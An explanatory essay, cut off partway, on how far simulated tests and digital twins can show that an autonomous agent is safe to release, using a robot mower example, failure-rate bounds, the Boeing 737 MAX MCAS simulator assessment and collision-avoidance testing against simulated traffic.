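# Simulation and digital twins as evidence that an autonomous agent is safe to release

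## What a simulated safety test is and what it can show

A simulated safety test runs an autonomous agent in a computer model of the place where it will work and records whether the agent does anything dangerous. A simulated crash hurts nobody, and a computer can stage more situations overnight than a test crew could in years. Aviation, nuclear power and the process industries already accept some changes to dangerous systems largely on simulated evidence. Developers of driverless cars, trading algorithms and AI agents would like to release their products on similar evidence. Whether they can do so depends on what passing a simulated test shows.

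### The terms

An autonomous agent chooses its own actions and carries them out without a person approving each one. Definitions differ mainly in how much human involvement they allow. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision about how far an agent runs without its user. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed products, includes systems that "make consequential decisions without continuous user input". *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that most AI agents are not completely independent. A definition that allows some human involvement is more useful for safety, because a single action that nobody checked beforehand can cause harm.

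One example is a robot lawnmower that decides where to drive, when to turn and when to stop its blade. The manufacturer has written new steering software and wants to know how often the blade will hit something other than grass, such as a foot, a dog or a garden hose. Any such contact counts as a failure, and mowing one lawn once counts as a run.

A simulator is a model of a system and its surroundings that engineers can run in place of the real thing. For a robotic mower, the model includes the wheels, motor and sensors, as well as the weather, the lawn and any people or animals that cross it. If the simulator leaves out dogs, its tests give no evidence about how the mower behaves around them, even if it models the mower itself perfectly.

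A digital twin is a simulator of one particular real system that engineers keep up to date with data from that system. A twin of one family's mower on its own lawn, for example, would reflect the current blade wear and mud. The term came out of planning work at NASA around 2010, and people have since used it much more broadly. The National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024) defines it more strictly than most, as a body of virtual information that imitates the structure, context and behaviour of a natural, engineered or social system, "is dynamically updated with data from its physical twin", can predict, and informs decisions. Information has to flow both ways, with measurements correcting the model and the model's predictions changing what people or controllers do to the real system.

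The live link makes the simulator resemble this particular mower. If the left wheel slips more in August than it did in May, the twin can be updated to match. Engineers can also keep checking the simulator's predictions against measurements taken soon afterwards. But the link adds less to the case for releasing a new agent than the word "twin" suggests. New data adjust the numbers in a model but may not correct its equations, and the National Academies warn that data cannot resolve some errors in a model's form. Each update also changes the simulator slightly, so an old validation gradually stops applying, and the National Academies committee therefore wants validation to be continual. Before release, the data also come from a lawn that the new software has never mown, so no sensor has recorded how the dog reacts to the new mower. CSIRO's *RAI Digital Twin*, a design guide from Australia's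 national science agency that recommends twins for testing AI systems before and during operation, acknowledges that the quality of the simulation model limits the results.

Verification means checking that the simulator computes what its designers intended. If they gave it an equation for a mower's stopping distance on grass, an engineer checks that the code implements the equation correctly and solves it accurately enough to calculate that distance. Validation means checking the simulator's output against measurements of the real system, for a stated use. To validate the simulator for wet lawns, the engineer triggers a stop on a real mower on wet grass and compares the measured skid with the simulated one. A simulator that correctly solves an equation for dry grass passes verification but fails this validation.

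The National Academies define validation as judging a model's accuracy "from the perspective of the intended uses of the model". An intended use is the decision people accept a simulator for and the range of conditions they accept it in. For example, the decision might be whether this version of the software may go on sale for fenced lawns with gentle slopes. Validation for that decision doesn't justify relying on the simulator for an open village green, even if the simulated grass looks realistic.

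Certification is a responsible body's formal finding that a system, in this case the mower, meets a stated safety requirement. A manufacturer's decision to release the mower because it is satisfied with its own simulated tests is not certification.

### Replay tests and interactive simulation

Whoever designs a simulated test of the mower must decide how the creatures that share the lawn with it will move. In a replay test, they follow a recording. A simulated dog, for example, takes the same path at the same speed as a real dog that was recorded crossing a lawn, whatever the mower does. If the mower stops in its way, the dog runs into it. In an interactive simulation, the dog responds to the mower by shying away, barking or giving chase.

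Driving researchers use several forms of replay. In the simplest, the software proposes a path and testers score how closely it matches what a human driver did, but the proposal never moves the car. *CriticalScenes* (2026) points out that a path that looks reasonable against the recording may turn out differently once the software must replan repeatedly from wherever it has put the car. In *DriveE2E* (2025), the tested car does move and receives fresh simulated views, while all the other vehicles keep to their recorded paths. The paper's comparison of test methods lists the other vehicles' lack of reaction as this method's limitation.

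Testers still have decent reasons to choose replay. *DriveE2E* also warns that reactive models may be unstable or unrealistic, whereas a recording at least shows something that happened. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) treats reactive traffic as essential for training but still tests among recorded vehicles. If the vehicles were reactive, a bad score might come from the tested software or from the model of the surrounding traffic, and the tester could not tell which.

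That worry has numbers behind it. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, ran the same driving planner through eight-second simulations and changed only the model of the surrounding vehicles. The rate of collisions involving the tested car came out as follows:

| Surrounding vehicles | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| Recorded paths | 1.53% |
| Simple rules, reacting to the vehicle in front | 2.33% |
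| Learned model without step-by-step reaction | 8.92% |
| Peng and colleagues' learned reactive model | 1.45% |

The planner was the same in every row, so a failure rate from simulation reflects both the agent and the simulated actors around it. An interactive simulator therefore needs to be validated for how those actors behave as well as for its physics. The rule-following vehicles react, yet they produced more collisions than the recordings did, so responsiveness alone does little to validate a simulator.

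### Three claims and a counting rule

Suppose the manufacturer runs the new software on 10,000 simulated lawns and the blade touches nothing but grass. People can take that result to support three different claims:

- The mower behaved well in these 10,000 runs.
- Its failure rate in the simulated conditions is low.
- Its failure rate in live use, on real lawns, is low.

The record of these runs shows that the agent behaved well in them, provided the simulator would have registered any contact. Concluding that the agent has a low failure rate in simulation requires a statistical inference from that record. The buyer cares about the live failure rate, and concluding that this is low requires a further inference from the simulator to the real world.

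If each run fails with probability p, and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 0.05 and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if n independent runs produce no failures, we can say with 95% confidence that the simulated failure rate is below about 3/n. For 10,000 runs without a failure, the bound is 0.0003, or three failures in 10,000 mowings. A mower with exactly that failure rate would still complete all 10,000 runs without a failure about one time in twenty.

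Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, pressed this rule on surgeons who were reporting operations without complications. They credited it to the statistician Hanley, who had published it in 1983. Looking at published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel, Eypasch and colleagues found that the clean records were compatible with rates from four in 1,000 up to 12 in 100, depending on the series. (Nuclear engineers use a relative of the same equation to draw tolerance limits from 59 runs.)

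The rule is easy to misuse. Ten thousand runs on forty lawn maps, with the dog shifted slightly each time, may contain far less information than the same number of independent runs. If the engineers fix a fault and then rerun the lawns that exposed it, they have partly fitted the software to the test. The bound also applies to the mix of conditions the simulator generates, so a simulator with nine dry afternoons for every wet one produces a bound for mostly dry weather.

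### The share of live situations that nobody simulated

The simulated lawns have dogs, children, hoses and rain. Perhaps they have no hedgehogs at dusk and no trampoline net sagging to blade height. The fraction of live situations that the simulation does not represent is the uncovered share, u, and the live failure rate is a weighted average:

live rate = (1 − u) × rate in covered situations + u × rate in uncovered situations

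Grant the manufacturer quite a lot. The simulator is right about everything it covers, and it produces the covered situations in the same proportions as real lawns do, so the bound of 0.0003 carries over to them. Let the uncovered share be 1%. If nobody knows anything about the failure rate in that 1%, the only safe bound on it is 1, meaning failure every time. The bound on the live rate is then

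0.99 × 0.0003 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.0103

which is about 34 times higher than the simulated bound. Nearly all of it comes from the 1% that nobody simulated, so further simulated runs barely lower it.

| Evidence | Bound on live failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10,000 clean runs, 1% uncovered | 0.0103 |
| 1,000,000 clean runs, 1% uncovered | 0.0100 |
| 10,000 clean runs, 0.1% uncovered | 0.0013 |
| 10,000 clean runs, 1% uncovered, and 300 clean real trials in uncovered situations | 0.0004 |

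The last row applies the 3/n rule a second time. Three hundred clean real trials put the failure rate below about 0.01 in uncovered situations, which make up only a hundredth of live use. (The two bounds hold together with at least 90% confidence, not 95%.) On these assumptions, a few hundred well-chosen real trials are worth more than another 990,000 simulated runs. They are hard to choose, though, because they must be a fair sample of situations the manufacturer failed to think of.

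The 0.0103 figure is a ceiling, so the true rate may be far lower. A mower that stops for dogs will probably stop for hedgehogs too, but clean runs with dogs don't establish this, because it depends on the mower's sensors and the size of hedgehogs. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) observes that scenarios that appear safe in simulation may still fail on the real system. A pass in simulation followed by a failure of the same property in the real system is a false clearance, and testers can count false clearances only if they also test the real system.

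The 1% was also an assumption, and someone has to estimate it. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) bounds a related quantity, the probability that the next session with an AI system brings a kind of failure that testing has not yet found. The method extends an old technique for estimating how many animals belong to species nobody has caught. The more often tests are still finding new kinds of failure, the higher this probability is. The bound stays valid however often the developer checks it before deciding to stop testing, unlike an ordinary confidence limit for a fixed number of tests.

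Li and colleagues tried the method on about 5,000 records of coding agents, with failures sorted into 538 kinds. It needed 3,045 sessions on average to certify only that the chance of an unseen kind had fallen below 10%. The sessions must also come from live use, or from a source whose probabilities differ from live use by a known and bounded ratio. That ratio is infinite for a situation that occurs on real lawns but never in the simulator, so the method cannot find the uncovered share from simulated runs alone. The method also does not weigh harm, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, so a rare failure that maims someone counts the same as a rare failure that cuts a flower.

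Even a good estimate can go out of date on the day of release, because the agent's presence can change which situations arise. The dog slept through the owner's mowing but chases the robot. The owner used to pick up the hose before mowing but is now indoors when the mower starts. Recordings made before release don't contain these situations, because the mower causes them. If they raise the uncovered share from 1% to 3%, the bound on the live rate rises from 0.0103 to 0.0303, even though the software and test results are unchanged. In trading, the corresponding effect is market response, the change in prices, orders or rivals' behaviour that the agent's actions cause. An interactive simulation can include such effects if its designers know how the dog or the market will respond to an agent it has never encountered.

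### Reading bounded evidence as a guarantee

Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, warn against treating evidence from a bounded test as an unbounded guarantee about deployment. They use "sandbox" for any controlled and instrumented test environment, which can be a simulator or a digital twin. They propose reporting results in a fixed form that states the sandbox, the assumptions and measurements, the property the system has, the set of scenarios over which it holds, and the uncertainty. Such a result "supports, but does not by itself prove" the claim about deployment. They add that a large number of scenarios does not amount to coverage if the scenario generator leaves out rare interactions or human behaviour.

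They also give a rule for judging how strongly a result supports a deployment claim. An assessor lists everything the claim requires, such as fidelity, coverage and transfer from simulator to field, and grades the evidence for each as Absent, Weak, Moderate or Strong. The claim as a whole gets the lowest of these grades, so improving anything except the weakest item does not change it. The million-run row above shows almost the same effect.

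Singh and colleagues apply the rule to a driving system with a high success rate in the CARLA simulator. They rate the evidence that it is ready for city streets as Weak, because the timing is unrealistic and nobody has compared the results with field data. They rate the same evidence as Strong for the narrower claim that a new version still works in the simulator. Their second case is an attack detector tested on a physical water-treatment rig. The evidence has six Strong grades but is rated Weak for the claim that the detector would protect a real plant. The rig is one plant with one fixed set of attacks, so making it more realistic would not help much. For an AI agent that succeeds on mock websites and tools, the evidence is rated Absent for safety with a user's real accounts, where its mistakes could be irreversible.

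The rule's verdict depends on which items the assessor considers necessary, and Singh and colleagues assigned the grades themselves, without an independent panel. They base the choice of necessary items on published safety standards where these exist, and acknowledge that none yet applies to AI agents that use tools. Experts on the credibility of simulations had earlier considered such a combined grade but chose to report the scores separately. Using the lowest grade is a sensible way to limit overclaiming, but it doesn't estimate risk, since a grade of "Weak" is compatible with a live failure rate of one in ten or one in a million. The uncovered-share calculation does produce a number, though only if the assessor can quantify what the simulator leaves out.

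Each industry and developer should therefore explain why they expect a low failure rate in simulation to hold in live use. The explanation should cover who checked the simulator against reality and for which intended use, how they know what it leaves out, whether the simulated people, machines and markets respond to the new agent, and what evidence from the real system covers what the simulation does not.

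## Flight simulators and the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation uses simulators to train pilots and to help show that a new aircraft design is safe. The rules for checking a training simulator against the real aircraft are detailed. The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can go wrong when simulators are used to judge a design's safety. Boeing had pilots fly a simulated failure of a new automatic function, judged that crews would cope with it, and designed the function on that basis. In October 2018 and March 2019, the function acted on false sensor readings and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

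### How the FAA qualifies a training simulator

*14 CFR Part 60* (2016), a regulation from the US civil aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), governs the simulators in which pilots train, take flying tests and gain required experience. An airline or training school that wants to use one must supply measurements of the real aircraft, including the manufacturer's flight-test data and any later data that reflect a relevant change in how the aircraft flies. The FAA may also accept predictions and results from the manufacturer's engineering simulations.

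The simulator then goes through objective tests, in which it performs a manoeuvre and engineers compare the result with the flight-test record. Table A2A, in an appendix to the rule, says how closely the two must match. Three of its entries are:

| Manoeuvre | Permitted difference from the aircraft |
|---|---|
| Tightest turn on the ground | 0.9 m or 20% of the turn radius |
| Normal take-off | 3 knots of airspeed, 1.5° of pitch, 1.5° of angle of attack and 6 m of height |
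| Normal climb | 3 knots of airspeed, and 0.5 m/s or 5% of the climb rate |

(Angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If it gets too large, the wing stalls and loses lift.)

A pilot qualified on the aircraft also flies every task listed for that grade of simulator and confirms that the simulator performs and handles like the aircraft "within the normal operating envelope", the range of conditions in ordinary flight. FAA staff then do their own evaluation, which again combines measurements with pilots' judgement.

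A simulator that passes receives a Statement of Qualification, which lists the aircraft model, its engines and instruments, and the training tasks the simulator is qualified for. It also gives the simulator's level, which for full flight simulators runs from A to D. Levels A and B require a cockpit that moves in at least three of the six possible ways. Levels C and D require all six, and D also requires realistic flight deck sounds. In effect, the statement defines the simulator's intended use. An airline that wants to use the simulator for a task the statement doesn't cover must have it evaluated further, and the FAA has separate requirements for practising full stalls, recovery from upsets and flight with ice on the wings.

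To keep a simulator qualified, the airline must run the objective tests every year and check the simulator within the 24 hours before use. The FAA also repeats its own evaluation at intervals set in the simulator's statement of qualification. If a required part breaks, the airline normally has 30 days to fix it and meanwhile can't use the simulator for any manoeuvre that needs the part. A simulator loses its qualification automatically if the airline skips the inspections, fails to replace a missing master record of its test results within 30 days, or moves the simulator to another location, however near. The FAA can also withdraw qualification if it finds that a simulator no longer meets the standard, usually with at least 30 days' notice.

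Pilots must train for a new aircraft before all of its flight-test data exist. The FAA can therefore grant interim qualification to a simulator built on predicted data, if a limited set of flight tests supports the predictions. Interim qualification normally ends after two years.

These rules specify who checks the simulator, against which measurements, for which use and how often. But they check how well the simulator reproduces the aircraft, while the trainee supplies the human behaviour. The tolerances above don't test any prediction about what a crew will do.

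### Simulation as evidence for certification

Part 60 covers only training devices. The engineering simulators that manufacturers use to design and certify aircraft are accepted by other routes. *When Flight Modelling Is Used to Reduce Flight Testing Supporting Aircraft Certification* (2021), a recommended practice from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, gives guidance for cases where flight modelling could reduce the flight testing needed for certification. According to the document, the same practices may suit qualification, the usual term for approving a training device. A manufacturer must show by analysis, testing or both that its design meets each requirement, and simulator results form part of that case.

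In certification by analysis, validated models replace some flight or structural tests. Bekemeyer, Geisbauer and colleagues (2025) write in *Challenge Problem Overview for the Certification by Analysis Uncertainty Quantification Discussion Group* that the analysis must give a level of safety equivalent to that of a flight test. Their team, from Boeing, Airbus, NASA and the German Aerospace Center, still describes certification as fundamentally built on physical testing.

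There is a safety argument for using more simulation, as well as a financial one. Writing in *Aerospace America* in 2022, Keith Button described the 2011 crash of a Gulfstream G650 business jet during a test take-off, which killed all four people aboard. The crew were trying to meet a target take-off speed that the aircraft could not safely achieve. US accident investigators concluded that a simulation or physics-based analysis could have revealed this beforehand.

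The standard example of accepted analysis is the installation of a satellite antenna, under a streamlined cover called a radome, on the roof of an already certified aircraft. The manufacturer has to show that the cover will not disturb the airflow enough to make the aircraft vibrate. Manufacturers have certified large antenna installations by analysis since the early 2000s, and both the FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) have accepted airflow calculations for this purpose. EASA has also specified what kind of airflow code is good enough. The change is small, the original aircraft has already been flight-tested, and the calculation covers only one narrow question.

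The main guidance appeared within about a year. Mauery wrote *A guide for aircraft certification by analysis* (2021) for NASA. Bekemeyer and colleagues report that it also uses the added antenna as an example and sets out a programme of work on measuring the uncertainty of predictions. EASA's *Modelling & Simulation* (2020) proposed guidance on simulating the structures of large aeroplanes, including loads, fatigue and bird strikes. A British military rule, *Digital Models and Simulations Supporting Airworthiness-Related Decision-Making*, requires evidence that a simulation is credible and suits its intended use. Guidance for helicopters followed in *Preliminary Guidelines for the Rotorcraft Certification by Simulation Process* (2023).

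Regulators become more cautious the further a design moves from one they know. Willem Doeland, a structures specialist at EASA, told Button that the agency decides case by case. It has accepted virtual tests for parts of an aircraft that resemble a certified predecessor, provided flight and ground tests have validated the computer model. Rob Gregg, Boeing's chief aerodynamicist for airliners, hoped analysis would eventually replace half of the conditions flown in flight tests.

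One obstacle is that today's models predict airflow poorly near a stall, according to Juan Alonso, a Stanford professor and a co-author of the NASA guide. The usual method's estimate of a wing's maximum lift can differ by 10% to 15% from that of a more detailed method that needs far more computation. Another obstacle is deciding how much certainty is enough. Bekemeyer and colleagues have set a shared test problem in which teams predict the loads on a radome and state their uncertainty, with results due in January 2027. The exercise doesn't set an acceptable level of confidence, because the industry still has to work that out with the regulators. *Accelerating Aircraft Verification and Certification* (2026) still lists matching models to physical test data as a key challenge.

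All of this concerns the physics of the aircraft. Gregg also hoped that simulation could extend certification to situations too dangerous to fly, such as several engines failing together. The crew's actions matter a great deal in those situations, and a better airflow model won't predict them.

### What MCAS did and how Boeing classed its failure

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, mounted higher and further forward. At high angles of attack, they push the nose up and make the control column feel lighter than the regulations allow. To correct this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Boeing first intended MCAS for fairly high speeds and later extended it to low speeds.

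*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board, is the clearest account of how Boeing assessed the 737 MAX's MCAS software. The board took part in the Indonesian and Ethiopian accident investigations. As originally delivered, MCAS moved the stabilizer when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps up and the angle of attack passed a threshold. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. If the angle-of-attack reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS moved the stabilizer again.

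The aircraft had two sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS took its reading from only one on any given flight. A single broken sensor could therefore make the software push the nose down repeatedly while the aircraft was flying normally.

In a functional hazard assessment, engineers class possible failures by severity as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and the class determines how much protection the design needs. Boeing classed unwanted movement of the stabilizer by MCAS in normal flight as "major", meaning that it should be rare and might reduce control or add to the crew's workload. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), an investigation by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, notes that this rating was not severe enough to require backup features such as a second sensor input.

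### What the pilots flew in the simulator

To support the classification, Boeing asked pilots to assess the failure in an engineering flight simulator. Engineers moved the simulated stabilizer as fast and for as long as MCAS would have, up to the maximum MCAS could command. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and felt the column grow heavier. When Boeing revised MCAS for low-speed flight in March 2016, pilots assessed it again in a motion simulator, and the classification stayed the same.

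Boeing told the NTSB that it had made several assumptions about the crew, based on FAA guidance:

- Pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it with the normal controls, without a special procedure.
- Countering it would take no exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots would act immediately to relieve the heavier control forces, for example by re-trimming.
- Trained crews would follow the procedures they had memorised.

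If the movement continued, Boeing expected the crew to recognise a runaway stabilizer, a failure that 737 pilots already had a checklist for. The checklist includes switching off the electric motor that drives the stabilizer and trimming by hand.

The simulator tests left out the cause of the failure, a false angle-of-attack reading. Boeing's engineers commanded the stabilizer's movement directly because, Boeing said, it wanted to see how pilots responded to the movement whatever had set it off. But a false angle-of-attack reading can also set off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall. It also corrupts the airspeed and altitude readings on one side, which triggers alerts that the two pilots' instruments disagree. None of these effects appeared in the simulator tests, and the stabilizer safety assessment that the NTSB reviewed did not cover them either.

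| What the crew met | Simulator test | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian Airlines 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilizer pushing the nose down | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Heavier control column | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stick shaker | No | Yes | Yes |
| Airspeed and altitude disagreement alerts | No | Yes | Yes |

### What happened in flight

The failure first appeared on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia the day before the first crash. The left sensor read about 20° too high, the stick shaker ran for the whole flight, and MCAS kept trimming the nose down. The crew countered it several times before they noticed the pattern and switched off the stabilizer motor. The captain switched the motor on again, the problem returned, and he left it off for the rest of the flight. The crew worked through three checklists and landed safely.

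The next crew, on Lion Air flight 610, had the same faulty reading. They countered more than 20 nose-down movements in about six minutes, did not fully counter the last few, and crashed into the Java Sea. All 189 people aboard died.

On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, the left sensor read about 59° higher than the right. The crew discussed the cut-out switches and appear from the flight data to have used them, as Boeing had expected crews to do. But the stabilizer had already moved a long way, and they had to keep pulling hard to hold the aircraft level. The electric trim was working again about half a minute before the crash, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more five seconds after the pilots' last short trim inputs. All 157 people aboard died.

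The NTSB found that the crews on these three flights responded differently from one another and that none responded as Boeing had assumed. It concluded that the assessment had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots.

Boeing's test gave a false clearance because it supported the claim that a crew would promptly recognise and control an unwanted MCAS movement, which real crews did not do reliably. The simulator moved the stabilizer as MCAS would and reproduced the resulting forces and nose-down motion, but it did not reproduce the conditions in which a crew would have to work out what was happening. The NTSB did not trace the false clearance to an error in the simulated aerodynamics.

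The simulation was also interactive, with real pilots at the controls instead of the mathematical models of pilot response used to test collision-avoidance systems. That was not enough, because the pilots were responding to a simpler emergency than the one the accident crews faced. A pilot who also has a rattling control column, a stall warning and conflicting instruments may reasonably start with a different checklist than one who has only a turning trim wheel to diagnose.

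Boeing's test left a very large share of this failure uncovered. It simulated unwanted MCAS movement without the accompanying alerts, but the alerts occurred on all three flights. Repeating that test another thousand times would not have shown the effect of the movement and alerts together, though giving the simulator a false sensor reading and letting every connected system react might well have.

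### Boeing's and the FAA's account, and the critics'

Boeing said in its defence that it had followed the rules. Its assumptions about pilots were the same for all its models and agreed with the FAA's flight-test guidance, which is to assume that a pilot will act immediately to relieve control forces. Boeing also told the House committee that its experts and pilots had discussed repeated MCAS activation caused by a faulty sensor. They saw no need for a redesign because they believed crews could manage it with "well-understood piloting techniques and procedures". After the Lion Air crash, a draft FAA review found gaps in what Boeing had told the agency about MCAS but no breach of the regulations.

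The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure was much harsher, blaming faulty technical assumptions and a lack of openness at Boeing, and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. In December 2015, a Boeing engineer had asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, another engineer asked about faulty readings, and a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. The committee also cited the Transportation Department's inspector general, who found that Boeing had presented MCAS as a change to an existing trim system that would act only in limited conditions, so FAA engineers gave it little attention. The committee concluded that the regulatory system itself was flawed, because two aircraft that complied with the regulations had crashed.

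These accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. If Boeing did follow the guidance when it assumed that pilots would respond correctly, then the guidance allowed manufacturers to make that assumption without testing it under realistic conditions, which is close to the NTSB's own conclusion. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already warned in 2002 that existing ways of assessing human error were not very satisfactory. But the committee's evidence suggests that the sensor failure was foreseeable, because Boeing staff had raised and discussed it, and sensors of this type had a history of damage and failure.

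The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked the FAA to have Boeing reassess the MAX, taking into account every alert that could accompany a failure, and to have makers of other airliners do the same wherever they had assumed that pilots would respond promptly and correctly. It also asked the FAA to tell foreign regulators about the problem, develop validated methods for testing assumptions about pilots, and write those methods into its rules and guidance. The last two recommendations were to set standards for cockpit systems that show a crew which problem to deal with first, and then to require that such systems be installed.

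### How the redesigned aircraft was tested

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019 and cleared it to return on 18 November 2020. The FAA's summary of its review (2020) describes changes that make the aircraft depend less on a quick response from the crew. MCAS now compares the readings from both sensors and ignores them if they differ by more than 5.5°. It can act only once each time the angle of attack rises, and it must stop while the pilots still have enough control to fly the aircraft with the column alone. Another monitor shuts down false stabilizer commands from the flight control computers.

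The FAA carried out about 50 hours of its own flight and simulator tests and analysed more than 4,000 hours of Boeing's. That is too few hours to establish an airliner's failure rate. By the 3/n rule, 4,000 independent hours without a failure would only put the rate below about one in 1,300 hours. The tests were useful mainly because engineers could deliberately cause particular failures and see whether the new protections worked.

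This time the simulator tests included the initial fault, a false high angle-of-attack reading. Boeing and the FAA used simulator and flight tests to examine its effects, and those of a fault in a single circuit of a flight control computer. Some critics had suggested that the accident crews could not turn the manual trim wheel against the force of the air, so the FAA required Boeing to calculate those forces, check the simulator's predictions in flight and use a mock-up to measure how hard pilots could pull. Boeing and the FAA also extensively tested how the aircraft stalls with and without MCAS.

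Boeing and the FAA evaluated the new design in an engineering simulator with Boeing pilots and with crews from airlines that flew the MAX. They chose the airline pilots to represent a range of employers, experience and seniority. Separately, regulators and airline crews from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union assessed the aircraft and its proposed training at London Gatwick Airport, finishing in September 2020. They found the changes suitable for operation and the training acceptable.

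Those tests were much closer to airline flying than the original assessment, but by 2020 every MAX pilot had heard of MCAS. Crews who know what a test is about probably recognise the failure faster than crews who meet it unprepared. This makes the design changes more important, because they reduce the harm a slow or mistaken response can do, so the safety case relies less on predicting that response correctly.

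The FAA changed the assumption about pilots in the same way. After any foreseeable failure of the MAX's stabilizer system, safe flight must no longer depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. In its review, the FAA concluded that no failure of the wider trim system, which includes MCAS, now requires exceptional skill or immediate action. Pilots still have a role in handling failures. Boeing added or revised eight emergency procedures, and the FAA required special training before any US airline pilot could fly the aircraft again.

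That change applies to one aircraft. It is less clear how far the FAA has since extended it to the general guidance that Boeing relied on. In Europe, EASA's *Certification Memoranda Overview* (2024) lists an August 2024 memorandum on using reports from airline service to identify unsafe conditions arising from human performance. Such reports help regulators catch wrong assumptions about crews once an aircraft is in service. The NTSB had asked for validated ways to catch them earlier, during certification.

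## Aircraft collision avoidance tested against simulated traffic

Unlike Boeing in its MCAS test, engineers who test collision avoidance systems mostly use mathematical models of pilots, which they run through millions of simulated encounters based on real traffic. This is probably aviation's most successful use of simulation to judge automated decisions that depend on what somebody else does. The system acts in the last minute or so before a possible collision, when flight planning and air traffic control have failed to keep two aircraft apart. The pilots usually carry out its instructions by hand, so engineers have to predict the behaviour of two aircraft, their crews and often two collision avoidance computers.

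### What TCAS II and ACAS X do

The United States required large aircraft to carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) after mid-air collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986. The current generation, TCAS II, queries nearby aircraft's transponders, radio units that reply with identity and altitude. It issues a traffic advisory to warn the crew that another aircraft is close and, if the danger grows, a resolution advisory telling them to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed.

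*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes how TCAS chooses its instruction to the pilot. The software extends both aircraft's paths in straight lines and checks how soon and how closely they will pass. If the result crosses a threshold, it projects a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming that the pilot waits five seconds and then accelerates steadily, and selects the direction that gives more vertical separation. It then picks the gentlest instruction in that direction that achieves the required separation. In one example, the requirement is 400 feet, and the software chooses a descent at 1,500 feet per minute rather than 2,500 because the slower descent is enough.

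The real logic has many more rules, added over many years. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (2010), nobody knew anymore what justified some of them. Changing one rule could affect the collision risk and the number of alerts in ways that were hard to predict.

The successor, ACAS X, replaces the rules with a table of penalties that a computer works out in advance. In ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, each entry describes a situation with five quantities: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the previous advisory, and the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. The designers assigned a very large penalty to a collision and smaller penalties to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory.

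The computer starts at the moment when horizontal separation runs out and works backwards. For a situation s and an advisory a, the expected cost is

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min Q(s′, a′)

Here c is the immediate cost, P is the probability that s leads to the next situation s′, and the minimum is the cost of the best advisory available in s′. The sum covers every possible s′. This method, called dynamic programming, finds the best policy for the model it uses, so the policy depends heavily on the model's probabilities. The model assumes that the other aircraft accelerates at random, with no bias up or down, and that the pilot responds after a random delay.

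Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, say that noisy sensors and variable pilot behaviour are among the reasons a robust system is hard to build. TCAS works from a single best estimate of where the other aircraft is. ACAS X assigns a probability to each of a set of possible situations and chooses the advisory with the lowest average penalty, weighted by those probabilities. When the other aircraft is at nearly the same altitude and still some way off, the best choice is often to wait, because it is not yet clear which aircraft will end up higher.

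### Traffic built from radar records

An encounter model is a probability model of how aircraft behave when they come close to each other. Lincoln Laboratory built its US model from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. Engineers picked out the close encounters and fitted two linked sets of probabilities, one for the starting positions and speeds and one for how each aircraft's motion changes from moment to moment. If both aircraft are in contact with air traffic control, the model generates their paths together, because a controller's instructions may affect both. For aircraft flying visually without a controller, it generates each path separately.

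ACAS X's developers spent 15 months alternating between simulated tests and adjustments to the logic. This is sensible engineering, but it also fits the logic to the test encounters, so traffic from elsewhere is a better check. EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic, supplied such a check. Its *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) describes a model that adapts the US model to 12 million flight hours of European radar data, mostly from 2015 and 2016.

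The recorded crews had sometimes been following TCAS advisories, so EUROCONTROL removed the effect of those manoeuvres wherever the data showed an advisory. Otherwise, some simulated aircraft would have taken avoiding action before the system under test acted. EUROCONTROL also found too few dangerous encounters in the recordings to measure collision risk directly, so it generated millions of new ones with the same statistical profile, except that the aircraft always passed within 500 feet horizontally. A French engineering firm and Lincoln Laboratory examined samples on their own simulators.

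These encounters were equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours but were based on only 12 million hours of observation. By the 3/n rule, if a behaviour never appears in 12 million hours, we can be 95% confident only that it happens less than about once in four million hours. The model can combine recorded features in new ways, but more sampling won't produce a manoeuvre that nobody recorded.

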